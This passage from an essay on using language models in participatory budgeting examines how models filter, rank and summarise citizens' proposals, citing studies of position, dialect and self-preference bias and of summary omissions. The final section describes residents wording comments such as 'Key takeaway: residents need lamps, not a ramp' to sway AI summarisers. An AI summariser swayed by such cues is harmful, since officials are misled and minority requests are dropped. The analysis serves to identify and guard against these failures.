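Proposers can gain by holding an idea back. Suppose the city uses the nomination rule and Person 1 knows how the others will vote. Person 1 leaves out the ramp and proposes projects 4, 5 and 10. Without the ramp on the ballot, the others vote for their second, third and fourth favourites. Projects 4 and 5 now get three votes each, projects 2 and 3 get two, and project 2 wins the tie. The city therefore funds two of Person 1's top three projects instead of one. Persons 4 and 5 had two of their top three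 funded before and now have none.

This trick requires a good forecast of the vote. Rey and colleagues show that if Person 1 can see everyone's proposals but assumes the worst about the votes, they have no reason to hold anything back under the nomination rule. The other rules can still reward strategic proposing in that case.

They also prove a more general result about people who can propose only projects they have thought of themselves. If the shortlist must keep enough projects to use up the budget, and the voting rule also spends whatever it can, no shortlisting rule can make honest proposing always the best choice. Their proof uses two people and two projects, with money for one. Each person has thought only of the project they like less. Whichever project wins, the person who proposed it would have got the one they prefer by proposing nothing. Neither could plan this, because neither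 knows about the project they would prefer. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that residents will often find a way to cheat.

A filter can do the same damage by mistake. If Harbrook's eligibility check wrongly rejects the ramp, projects 4 and 5 win, just as they did when Person 1 withheld it. Nobody else will propose the ramp, because nobody else has thought of it. A wrongly rejected playground is more likely to reach the ballot anyway, since several residents have probably asked for one. Filtering errors therefore do the most harm when they remove ideas that few people have but many would support.

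### Merging proposals that look alike

Rey and colleagues designed their third rule, the median-based rule, to keep similar proposals from filling the shortlist. It uses a distance between each pair of proposals that measures how different they are. The rule sorts the proposals into groups and shortlists the most central member of each. The total cost of the shortlisted proposals may not exceed a chosen multiple of the budget. Among the groupings that meet this limit, the rule picks one that minimizes the largest distance between any proposal and the shortlisted member of its group.

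A hypothetical case shows what can go wrong. Harbrook has room for two projects of equal cost. A similarity score places four proposals along a line: the ramp at 0, lamps for the river path at 1, benches at 2 and a playground at 10. The rule puts the first three in one group and the playground in another. It shortlists the lamps, which are in the middle of their group, and the playground.

Suppose that Ana proposed both the ramp and the lamps, Ben proposed only the ramp, Carla the benches and Dev the playground. The shortlist includes something from Ana and Dev but nothing from Ben or Carla. Replacing the lamps with the ramp would cost the same, and Ana and Dev would still have one project each, but Ben would have one too. The rule therefore left Ben out without benefiting anyone. The equal-representation rule never does this, but Rey and colleagues prove that median-based rules can, whatever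 multiple of the budget the city allows, because the distances don't account for who proposed what.

The case also shows that the number of places on the shortlist affects which proposals count as similar. With four places, each of the four proposals would be listed separately, but with two, the lamps have to represent both the ramp and the benches, even though the proposals haven't changed. A language model that has to reduce 410 texts to 260 may likewise lower its threshold for similarity to meet the limit, and that threshold is harder to inspect than a number.

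Similar wording doesn't reliably show that one project can replace another. "Close Mill Lane to cars" and "Keep Mill Lane open to cars" are opposite requests that share a place, a topic and most of their words. *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation* (2025), which recommends that AI alert residents to duplicates, gives a less obvious example. In its hypothetical case, a resident asks for a computer lab at a community centre because many local students can't do homework that needs the internet. The AI assistant finds a proposal for free Wi-Fi at the same centre and reports a 70% overlap. The Wi-Fi would help students who own a laptop, but the lab would also help those who don't. A better test is whether building one project would satisfy the person who asked for the other. In the paper's design, the resident can at least answer that question before anyone merges the proposals.

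The median-based rule at least keeps somebody's project intact, whereas Harbrook's model writes a combined proposal for each group. The ramp then can't be funded without the lamps, and the combined proposal costs more than the ramp alone. Under the greedy rule, Harbrook might skip a €280,000 river-path package because only €100,000 remains, even though the ramp by itself would have fitted at €60,000.

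Leaving near-copies alone also causes problems. If a cycling club's members submit 15 versions of a proposal for one popular lane, a model that ranks by predicted votes will give them similar scores, and they could make up a quarter of the 60 proposals that the engineers can assess. Copies that reach the ballot can also split the vote. Suppose 900 residents want the lane, three versions are on the ballot, and each supporter picks one. If the votes divide evenly, each version gets 300 and loses to a rival proposal with 400.

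Large platforms can hardly avoid automated grouping. Brazil's national participation platform had accumulated over 60,000 proposal records by March 2026, according to *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026). *Semantic Clustering of Civic Proposals* (2025) describes how the platform uses clustering to sort proposals, because their classification helps determine who will be responsible for carrying them out. No one seems to have published a count of how often such systems merge proposals that their proposers would have kept apart. A city could produce one cheaply by showing the proposers a sample of the merged texts.

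### How small differences add up

A proposal has to survive every stage, so a modest disadvantage at each one can become a large one by the end. Suppose, hypothetically, that each stage of a three-stage filter passes 95% of one group of proposals and 80% of another, equally good group. After three stages, 86% of the first group remains (0.95³) and 51% of the second (0.8³), so the gap has grown from 15 percentage points after the first stage to 35 after the third.

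Checking each stage separately can miss a gap between two groups that grows across stages. At each of the three stages, the second group's pass rate is 84% of the first group's. An auditor who accepts anything above 80% would approve every stage, yet over the whole process the second group's pass rate is 60% of the first's. The audit has to follow proposals from submission to ballot, which requires a record of each rejected or merged text and the stage at which it disappeared.

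The multiplication assumes that each stage removes 20% of the second group's remaining proposals. If one model does all three jobs and marks down the same features each time, it will already have removed most of the proposals at the first stage that it would reject at the second. If the stages would all reject exactly the same proposals, the total loss stays at 20%. Three models with different faults could therefore remove more proposals than one model used three times.

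The opposite holds when a proposal gets several chances and needs only one success, for example on appeal or in a later round. If each of three attempts has an independent 20% chance of failing, all three fail only 0.8% of the time. Rerunning a biased model doesn't give the proposal an independent chance, so a city that uses one model for its first check should use something else, preferably a person, for appeals.

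### What models favour when they select

The simplest way to select projects with a model is to give it the full list and ask for the best ones. Zambrano and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3 on six past budget votes in Toulouse, Wroclaw and Warsaw. They asked the models to pick the top 10, 20, 30 or 50% of projects and compared the picks with the residents' votes. The picks matched the votes about as well as random picks would, and giving the models a list of the previous round's winners made the match worse.

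The models did better when the researchers asked them to forecast each project's votes separately, after showing them the most similar projects from the previous round and their results. The rankings from these forecasts put roughly 67 to 78% of pairs of projects in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to help decide which projects engineers should look at first, but it is a weak basis for rejection. In Toulouse in 2024, a shortlist that kept every eventual winner would have had to include at least 140 of the 183 projects, whichever model and prompt the researchers used. That is a much larger share than Harbrook keeps, which is 60 of 260. Toulouse's projects had also passed an earlier shortlisting, so the test doesn't show how the method handles raw submissions.

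Zambrano and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting from past votes reinforces the status quo. A project much like last year's winner scores well even if the city has already built that winner, while a proposal for a ramp scores poorly if nothing like it has been on a ballot.

Experiments on other selection tasks show what sways models besides merit. Few of them use city proposals, so their results are useful for deciding what to test for but shouldn't be read as error rates for Harbrook.

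Length bias is the clearest case of improvement. In 2023, researchers reported that model judges (models that compare or score texts) gave considerable weight to length. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, with about 541,000 judgments in all, and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every model). But they used a single set of instructions to compare chatbot answers. A city that asks for "detailed" proposals might bring the bias back, since that criterion would reward length.

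Position bias has fallen too, but unevenly. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins departed from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.083 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a more recent model than either. It was 0.125 for Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which means one position won about 69% of the time with Qwen. The last two models also gave almost the same answers when the researchers repeated the test, so rerunning them in the same order would not reveal the bias.

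A small average gap can hide a lot of instability. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) measured how often a judge picked the same position after the two texts were swapped, and so chose a different text. When four judges had to choose a winner in 1,200 pairs each, this happened in 24 to 53% of pairs. If half of these reversals favour the first position and half the second, they cancel out in the average, but order still decides each of those comparisons, and a proposal can lose because of where it was placed.

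The same model can also behave differently across tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a gap of only 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which had models compare summaries, the order of the summaries affected Haiku's verdict in 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first both times in one.

Position bias is harder to predict in longer lists. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) had three models choose among eight products, randomly arranged in two rows of four. All three favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 leaned strongly towards the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 towards the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash towards the right. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to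 the top, so a city that kept correcting for the old bias would have made the new one worse.

Showing each pair in both orders, and treating a reversal as a tie, is a more reliable remedy than an instruction, but it doubles the number of comparisons. Harbrook's 260 proposals make 33,670 pairs, so comparing them all in both orders would take 67,340 comparisons, though a ranking doesn't need every pair.

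Comparing texts in pairs may also worsen dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) matched 2,019 tweets in African American Vernacular English with versions in Standard American English that had the same meaning. Three models rated the texts from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The standard versions got better ratings even when the models rated each text alone. The gap usually grew when the two versions appeared together, and for one model, DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. Further training narrowed some of the gaps for texts rated alone but worked less reliably for texts rated side by side.

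The models in that study are now old, and they were rating tweets for stereotyped traits, not proposals for merit. But the same bias could still affect how a model applies a criterion such as "clearly argued". Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, studied housing-related judgments across four varieties of English, including Nigerian Pidgin. They conclude that developers' training has reduced openly racial output but not the hidden associations with dialect. Zambrano and colleagues note that models are often better at comparing two items than at scoring one, so comparing proposals in pairs may be more accurate but less fair to residents who write in dialect.

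Models also tend to choose text that models wrote. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between human-written and machine-written descriptions of the same item. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Żatuchin rebuilt the results for 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 films, with five models as both writers and selectors. For products, the models chose GPT-4's description 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time.

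Żatuchin then tested whether each model favoured its own writing over other machine-written text. The estimated extra preference was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), a study based on 2,245 human-written résumés, reports that models favour résumés they generated themselves, so the result may depend on the task. A general preference for machine-written text is harder for a city to address. Harbrook could avoid self-preference by choosing a different model from the one most residents use, but residents who write without a model would still be at a disadvantage. Żatuchin's data come from models available by early 2025 and can't show whether newer ones still prefer machine-written text.

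Finally, models agree with one another more than human committees do. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) gave ten open models a job advertisement and two applicants and asked which one to interview. The study varied the applicants' race, gender and age across 76 occupations, and compared each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The share of applicants rejected by all ten models rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after. For comparison, if ten models each rejected half of all applicants at random, all ten would reject about 0.1% of them.

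Some of that agreement is desirable, because post-training also made the models better at matching qualifications to jobs. But it made them less likely to choose older applicants, and the rate of complete exclusion ranged from 12.2 to 21.7% across demographic groups. In these recent models, the newer kind of training increased the problem. If the same pattern holds when cities screen proposals, even fifty cities that each pick a different model may turn down many of the same ones.

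Models may make uniform choices partly because they respond strongly to a single visible cue. In the consumer-choice tests of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a higher rating made OpenAI's o4-mini 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product. Even GPT-4o mini, one of the less sensitive models, responded more than four times as strongly as people did. A like count or a department's endorsement beside a proposal might have a similar effect, so organisers should remove such cues before a model ranks the proposals.

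*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) is the early experiment closest to Harbrook's task, though it is now dated. It had GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 vote on 24 projects that 180 students in Zurich had already voted on. When free to approve any number of projects, the students approved anywhere from 2 to all 24, while GPT-4 Turbo approved about 5 and strongly favoured transport. Reversing the order of the list changed LLaMA-2's collective ranking almost completely. The students all saw the projects in the same order, so the experiment doesn't show whether order would have affected people less.

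### What voters see first

A gatekeeper may be able to keep a proposal from voters without removing it, by placing it far down a long list. *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (2026) gives proposal counts for a range of platforms, from 82 in Trier to 6,845 in Reykjavík and 10,860 in Barcelona. Reading even 459 proposals takes almost four hours at half a minute each.

*Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (Hausladen, 2026) reports that Munich residents submitted 1,043 proposals in 2025, of which 459 passed the eligibility check and appeared online. The 20 with the most likes went to the final vote. People can only like proposals they have seen, so the order of the online list helped decide which ones reached that vote.

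Hausladen simulated 7,134 residents browsing such a list. When proposals were sorted by date or by number of comments, the typical proposal got nine views, and only 7 or 8% reached a modest minimum of about 49 views, compared with 98% when the order was random. Sorting by comments also gives proposals near the top more views and therefore more comments, which keep them near the top. In Munich's 2026 round, one account wrote about 40% of all comments, mostly on its own proposals and those of one other account.

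The simulated residents follow Hausladen's assumptions about behavior, so these figures only illustrate what could happen. Random order is also the default on every platform in the paper's audit, including Munich's, so the neglect would arise only to the extent that residents switch to another order.

Hausladen's own design has a language model turn a resident's stated interests into a personal ranking, with a boost for proposals that few people have seen. In the simulation, this doubled the votes each person cast for projects other than the one that brought them to the site, from about 0.7 to 1.4. It did this by showing people almost nothing outside their chosen topic. That would hurt the ramp in Rey and colleagues' example, because its potential supporters hadn't thought of it and so wouldn't have listed it among their interests. Adding a few random proposals to every resident's list would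 give it a chance of being seen.

The order of items on the ballot also matters. Hausladen assumes that support falls with rank along a curve set between measurements of clicks on web search results and research on the advantage of being listed near the top of a ballot. For the ballot research, the paper relies on a 2013 article by Meredith and Salant. On this curve, the first item has a weight of 0.87, the tenth 0.40 and the last of Harbrook's 24 summaries 0.22, so a project that moved from first to last would lose about three-quarters of its support.

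The actual loss in Harbrook would probably be smaller, because all 24 summaries take only about six minutes to read. But it could still decide which project gets the last of the money. If the ballot lists projects in the order of the model's scores, any bias in those scores affects the vote as well as the shortlist. Harbrook can prevent this by shuffling the summaries for each online voter and printing paper ballots in several different orders.

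## Summarising: whose views reach the voters

Shuffling the ballot stops any one project from always coming first, but most voters still read only a 60-word summary of each project. Whoever writes the summary selects which points to keep, and voters can't support a request they never see. The writer also groups points that seem alike, rewords everything, and decides how much weight each point gets through its position, its length or a word such as "most". Each of these choices sets part of the agenda, however much or little the summary sways voters.

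### Four ways to misreport ten comments

Suppose Harbrook invites comments on the merged proposal for the river path, and ten residents reply. Five want lamps because the path is dark in the evening. Two oppose lamps because the light would shine into their bedrooms. One wants benches, one would rather spend the money on the library, and one wants a ramp because she can't get her wheelchair down the steps. An accurate summary of all ten replies, with the numbers and reasons, takes about 50 words.

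A summary can go wrong in four ways. Omission leaves out a point that somebody made. Misstatement attributes to people a view they didn't express. False consensus presents a divided group as if it agreed. Slanted framing states the facts correctly but in words that favour one side.

| Failure | What the summary might read |
|---|---|
| Omission | "Five residents want lamps and two object to the light. Others suggest benches or spending the money on the library." |
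| Misstatement | "Five residents want lamps, two object to the light, and a wheelchair user wants the steps repaired." |
| False consensus | "Residents agree that the river path needs better lighting." |
| Slanted framing | "Five residents want to feel safe on the path after dark, while two complain about lamps." |

An official who checks each sentence of the summary against the comments will catch the misstatement and the false consensus. That check won't catch the omission, because every sentence in that summary is true. To find it, the official has to look for each comment in the summary. Neither check catches the slanted version, which has the right numbers but gives a reason for the five residents' view and presents the other two as only complaining. "Two residents want to sleep at night, while five demand lights" would be just as accurate but slanted the other way.

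The practical effects differ too. If the summary omits the ramp, no voter can ask for it, whereas if it reports agreement about lighting, the engineers have no reason to look for lamps that light only the path. A submitter can cause such failures on purpose, but they also happen unintentionally.

### How well summaries cover minority opinions

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured omission from the point of view of the people who gave their opinions. They collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance and how to improve tipping. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, produced 750 summaries from different-sized batches of these opinions.

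Six new participants then judged each summary, 4,500 people in all. Each first wrote an opinion on the same question, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary reflected it, which is the summary's representativeness for that person. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

Paying people to compare thousands of opinions with every model's summaries would be too expensive, so the researchers trained a small language model on 80% of the ratings. Given a question, an opinion and a summary, it predicts the scores that a person with that opinion would give. On the ratings held back for testing, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's scores, where 1 would be perfect, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. The trained model is accurate enough to compare average scores over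 many opinions, but its prediction is weak evidence of whether a summary covers one resident's opinion.

Zhu and colleagues used this judge to compare 18 models. The models' overall averages ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a city would gain little by switching to the top model. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

The researchers collected 1,000 new responses to each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted only those who answered yes, not those who were unsure, as the minority. When models summarised all 1,000 responses to a question, every model represented the minority less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on the tariff question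 and was about 0.02 on the AI question. A gap of 0.08 corresponds to roughly 0.6 of a point on the 1-to-5 scale that people used.

People can be wrong about what most others think, so the researchers also identified minority opinions from the text itself. Software converted each opinion into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and marked the opinions that lay far from the others. Across all ten original questions, with 300 opinions each, these outliers scored on average 0.036 lower than the rest, with averages for individual models from 0.031 to 0.040. The gap was 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size.

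The outlier method can mistake odd writing for an odd opinion, but the gap is credible because self-reports, which don't have that weakness, show one in the same direction. It is harder to say whether the gap is unfair. Any short text will resemble common opinions more than rare ones, and Zhu and colleagues scored only summaries written by models, so nobody knows whether a careful human summariser would have left a smaller gap.

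In the test in the paper's appendix, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-30B were given lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, and average representativeness rose and fell along the list without favouring the beginning, the middle or the end. The paper's introduction nevertheless says that the order of the comments affects the summary, and some accounts of the work, including *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), cite it for that claim. Shuffling the list could still change a summary, since it could help one comment and hurt another without moving the average.

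### Who drops out of a parliamentary debate

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested five models on European Parliament debates and found that order did matter. It used 1,242 speeches from 50 debates in 2005 and 2006, a period for which official English translations exist. Each model summarised every debate twice, once from the English text and once from the original languages.

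Common similarity measures are poor at detecting when a summary leaves someone out. The researchers show this with an invented debate between three people about spending money on doughnuts. A summary that omitted one of the three scored 0.71 out of 1, while an acceptable paraphrase scored 0.62. The researchers therefore had a separate model reconstruct what every speaker had said from each summary alone. Software then compared each reconstruction with the person's actual speech. On the doughnut debate, this method scored the paraphrase higher (0.56) than the summary that omitted a speaker (0.51). Three human experts checked 30 of the real reconstructions, and 96% of their verdicts were that the reconstruction was accurate.

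The table shows scores calculated from the study's fitted curves for speakers at three points in a debate. The direct method gives the model the whole debate at once, and the stepwise method breaks the work into parts.

| Model | Direct: first speaker | Middle | Last | Stepwise: first speaker | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
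| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Under the direct method, the Claude models favoured people who spoke early. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, two small models that anyone can download, favoured those who spoke at the end and left out many who spoke in the middle. GPT-5 treated speakers much more evenly. An instruction to give all speakers equal attention didn't reduce the bias in any of the five models, and GPT-5's scores fell when the researchers added it.

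The stepwise method first summarises each speech separately under fixed headings: the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. The model then writes one summary per heading, covering all the speeches, and finally combines these into a single text. This treated speakers more equally in every model, but partly by representing early speakers less well. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the first speaker's score fell by 0.09 and a middle speaker's rose by 0.03.

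The step between summarising the speeches and combining the summaries matters for small models. When Phi-4 summarised each speech separately but combined the summaries straight away, the last speaker's score rose to 0.55 while the middle speaker's stayed at 0.08.

Speakers of less common languages also scored lower than English speakers. Cunningham and colleagues used the number of Wikipedia articles in a language as a rough guide to how much of it the models had seen in training. The effect was smaller than that of speaking order, and the stepwise method gave little or no help. The penalty remained when the models read official English translations, though the researchers had expected it to vanish. One explanation they offer is that the Parliament's translators often worked through a third language and lost some of the meaning. The measurement may also account for part of the penalty, because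 the software compares each reconstruction with the speech in its original language and is less reliable for rare languages.

The summaries included more of what members of left-of-centre parties said than of what other parties' members said, most clearly when Claude models wrote them. With Phi-4, this advantage was detectable only after the stepwise method had evened out the treatment of early and late speakers. If an audit finds no political bias in a weak summariser, the reason may therefore be only that the summariser leaves out too many people for the bias to show.

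The choice of models may partly explain why order mattered in the parliamentary study but not in Zhu and colleagues' test. GPT-5 showed little order bias in the first, and a smaller version of it showed none in the second. The tasks also differ. When 1,000 people answer one question, many make the same point, so a model that skips a comment in the middle will probably find its content in another. In a debate, each speech counts separately because the summary has to report who said what. A comment that nobody else makes, such as the request for a ramp, can be lost in the same way as a speech. Harbrook can protect it by summarising comments one at a time before combining the summaries.

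### Settling the positions before writing

The stepwise method still relies on the model to reconcile people who disagree. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step method that takes this task away from the model.

1. A language model reads each text and extracts its positions. Each position is a topic with a yes or a no.
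2. Ordinary software combines the positions under a fixed rule. It considers every possible set of collective answers, counts how many individual positions each set contradicts, and picks the set with the fewest contradictions. If several sets tie, it averages them.
3. A language model turns the collective answers into sentences and then into a paragraph. It doesn't see the original texts, so it can't reopen the decision.

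Suppose Harbrook applies this to the ten comments, with lamps, benches and the ramp as the topics. The library comment mentions none of them. Of the eight possible sets of answers, yes to all three contradicts the fewest positions, those of the two residents who oppose lamps. Answering no only to lamps contradicts five positions. Answering no only to the ramp contradicts three, those of the wheelchair user and the two residents who oppose lamps. The summary will therefore report support for lamps, benches and a ramp.

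The ramp does well because one resident wants it, nobody has objected, and the rule ignores silence. The result omits the views of the two residents who oppose lamps. Aghaebe and colleagues present their rule as an alternative to majority voting, but with yes-or-no positions it amounts to a separate majority vote on each topic. Contradictions on one topic don't affect those on another, so the software always picks the answer that more people gave. Splits of 5 to 2 and 500 to 2 produce the same result, and disagreement shows up only when there is an exact tie.

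Errors in the first step affect the final result. If the model reads the library comment as a no to all work on the path, the ramp and the benches are each tied at one to one, and the rule gives each a value of one half. A topic that isn't on the list can't appear. Aghaebe and colleagues tested their method on film reviews, using seven fixed topics such as plot and pacing. They chose the topics with the help of software that finds recurring themes. A list drawn up the same way for the river path might well include lighting and seating but not the ramp.

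The test covered 914 films, with about 94 reviews each. GPT-4.1 graded the summaries out of 10 on several qualities, including how well they preserved disagreements between reviewers. When the small model Llama 3.2 3B worked directly from the reviews, it scored 1.2 on disagreement and sometimes wrote computer code instead of a summary. When it worked from the combined positions, it scored 6.4. GPT-5's score fell from 6.7 to 5.1 with the same method. We would expect this drop from the arithmetic, because GPT-5 could report splits when it read the reviews, but the rule had already removed most of them from the combined positions.

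The small models' high scores may also overstate how well the method works. In the paper's sample summaries for one film, these models contrast good acting with a weak plot but don't tell the reader that the critics disagreed.

The main advantage for a city is that the rule is explicit. Residents can read it, recalculate the result and argue for a different rule, which they can't do when a model weighs the comments while writing the summary. Harbrook could keep the first and last steps and replace the majority rule with a plain count. The model would then have to report five for lamps, two against and one for a ramp.

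### Accuracy and tone in newer systems

Recent evidence on misstatement and framing comes mostly from studies of news summaries. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the tools built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Edge was the most accurate, with 88.3% of sentences supported, and Chrome the least, with 76.6%. Most errors came from loose wording or added background, and few from outright invention.

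The tools changed the tone far more often than they reversed the facts. They toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it and added anger to only 2% of those that didn't. Edge toned it down most often (73%) and Comet least often (42%). Xia and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it may be one for newspaper readers, but in a consultation anger can be informative. If the wheelchair user writes that she is furious after six years of asking for a ramp, "one resident requests a ramp" is accurate but leaves out how long she has waited and how much it matters to her.

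Models can also tone down some views more than others. Articles that favoured Republicans got a more neutral summary 41% of the time, compared with 23% for articles hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. After reading examples, Xia and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the articles express their stance rather than from a preference in the models. Either way, a summariser that softens praise for one side more than criticism of it helps the other side, even if every summary sounds neutral.

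In an earlier study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the older models changed the framing in 14.5 to 16% of their summaries of interviews and product reviews, and the small Phi-3 mini did so in 34.5%. The two studies measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether newer models are better.

The instructions can also bias a summary. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) had models summarise court opinions in roles such as the defence, the plaintiff or the judge. The role changed what the summaries included and how they were worded. The same ten comments may produce a different summary if Harbrook's template tells the model to write for the highways department rather than for residents.

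A model's own leanings may affect what it judges to be important. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gathered 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations and asked models to write comments on proposed rules. Most models' comments agreed most with those from government bodies, overlapping with up to 68% of their claims, and least with those from labour unions, overlapping with as little as 26%. The models' comments also lacked the personal experience found in people's comments. These figures aren't error rates for summaries, since the models were writing comments rather than summarising them. They do suggest that an official shouldn't expect a model to restore a missing view from general knowledge, especially a view based on personal experience.

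### Comparison with human summarisers

A city choosing a summariser needs to know how the model compares with the clerk who would otherwise do the work, but there is little direct evidence. The best figures are for sorting responses into themes, the step before writing the summary. According to Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025), Consult's sorting matched that of human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other 55% of the time. The 83% looks better than the tool's 62% match with a senior adviser in DSIT's earlier trial. But if the analysts started from Consult's output, as reviewers do in live use, they may have accepted themes they wouldn't have chosen on their own.

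For the Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1. The score falls both when the tool misstates a response by assigning a theme that reviewers reject and when it omits a theme that they would add.

A concern can also disappear when the model splits the remarks about it across several themes. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) compared the themes that people and a model found in the same research material on how vulnerable people interact with robots. The two groupings matched far better than chance, but the remarks that the human analysts had filed under "power dynamics" were spread almost evenly across three of the model's themes. Even if the model kept every remark, a reader of its list of themes wouldn't learn that power was a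 concern. The ramp could vanish the same way if the model filed one comment about it under "safety", another under "access to nature" and a third under "maintenance".

Models sometimes cover more of a group's views than people do. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulated discussions within six Swiss parties about 12 projects that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026. Model-written statements of up to 200 tokens generally covered more of the views within a party than its own press release did, though the advantage varied by party. This is weak evidence about real members, because models played the lawmakers. The comparison also favours the models, because parties write press releases to persuade people and don't want to publicise their disagreements. Real groups approved of the Habermas Machine's statements, but a group can approve of a statement that leaves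 out one member's views.

### Why a faithful average can hide a proposal

Suppose 1,000 residents comment on the river path, 20 of them want the ramp, and the summary doesn't mention it. A judge like Zhu and colleagues' gives the summary a representativeness of 0.65 for each of the other 980 residents but only 0.20 for each of the 20. The average is 0.641, compared with 0.650 if the summary had represented the 20 as well as everyone else. Leaving out the ramp lowers the average by 0.009, about the difference between the first and fourth models in their overall ranking. A city that picked its summariser by average score could easily choose one that leaves out the ramp every time.

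A perfectly proportional summary would also leave out the ramp. The 20 residents are 2% of those who commented, and 2% of a 60-word summary is about one word. Harbrook can fit every view from ten comments into a summary, but with 1,000 comments, proportional space leaves no room for a rare view, however carefully the model works.

The number of comments is also a poor guide to how many people would support a proposal. In Rey and colleagues' example, a faithful summary of the ideas would describe the ramp as one person's wish, although all five people would rank it first.

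Opinions and proposals therefore need different treatment. A summary can report opinions in proportion to how many people hold them, because its purpose is to describe what the group thinks. Proposals belong in a separate list that includes each distinct request once, however few people made it, with the number of supporters and a link to the original comments. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes a civic project that took a similar approach. It used a language model to write 124 short stories from residents' feedback, citing 401 different responses. The reviewers kept another 177 themes on the list even though these had too little material for a good story. The two researchers who knew the feedback best then read the whole list and added themes that were obviously missing.

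Such a list takes longer to read than a paragraph, and somebody still has to decide which requests are distinct. But it makes omissions easy to test for. Harbrook can take a random sample of comments, including some that only one person made, and count how many of the requests in them appear on the list. It can also report the representativeness score of the worst-served group next to the average. In the example with 1,000 comments, that score would be 0.20, and an official who saw it would know to check the comments for requests the summary had left out, such as the ramp.

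## Writing to please the model

A summary can leave out the Mill Lane ramp by accident, but a supporter of a rival proposal can also try to make that happen. Anyone who knows how Harbrook's model summarizes comments can write one that it is more likely to keep, without hiding a command in it. For example, "Key takeaway: residents need lamps, not a ramp" contains no argument, but it is already worded like a line from a summary.

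Ordinary persuasion gives a reader a reason that still counts after the writer admits to trying to persuade. If the wheelchair user tells a clerk that she mentioned her six years of waiting to win his sympathy, the six years still matter. But the clerk will discard four of five identical comments once someone admits to sending them all under different names. Writing to please a model usually wouldn't count either once the writer admitted to it, because it relies on features of the text that aren't reasons. People respond to some of the same features, so it isn't always clearly distinct from ordinary persuasion.

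### Speaking to the notetaker

*Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* (Evron and Schneier, 2025) argues that people in meetings will start to address the software that writes the minutes rather than their colleagues. It calls this "AI summarization optimization", after the search-engine optimisation that website owners use to rise in search results. A speaker might use phrases such as "key takeaway" and "action item", which match the headings that many notetakers fill in. They might also keep statements short, repeat them, contrast one point with another ("this, not that"), and speak early or when the topic changes.

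Evron and Schneier are making a forecast, and they ran no experiment. The research they draw on suggests that AI summarisers give too much weight to sentences that resemble summaries and to text near the start or end. It doesn't show whether speakers can change the minutes by rephrasing a point, or how many try.

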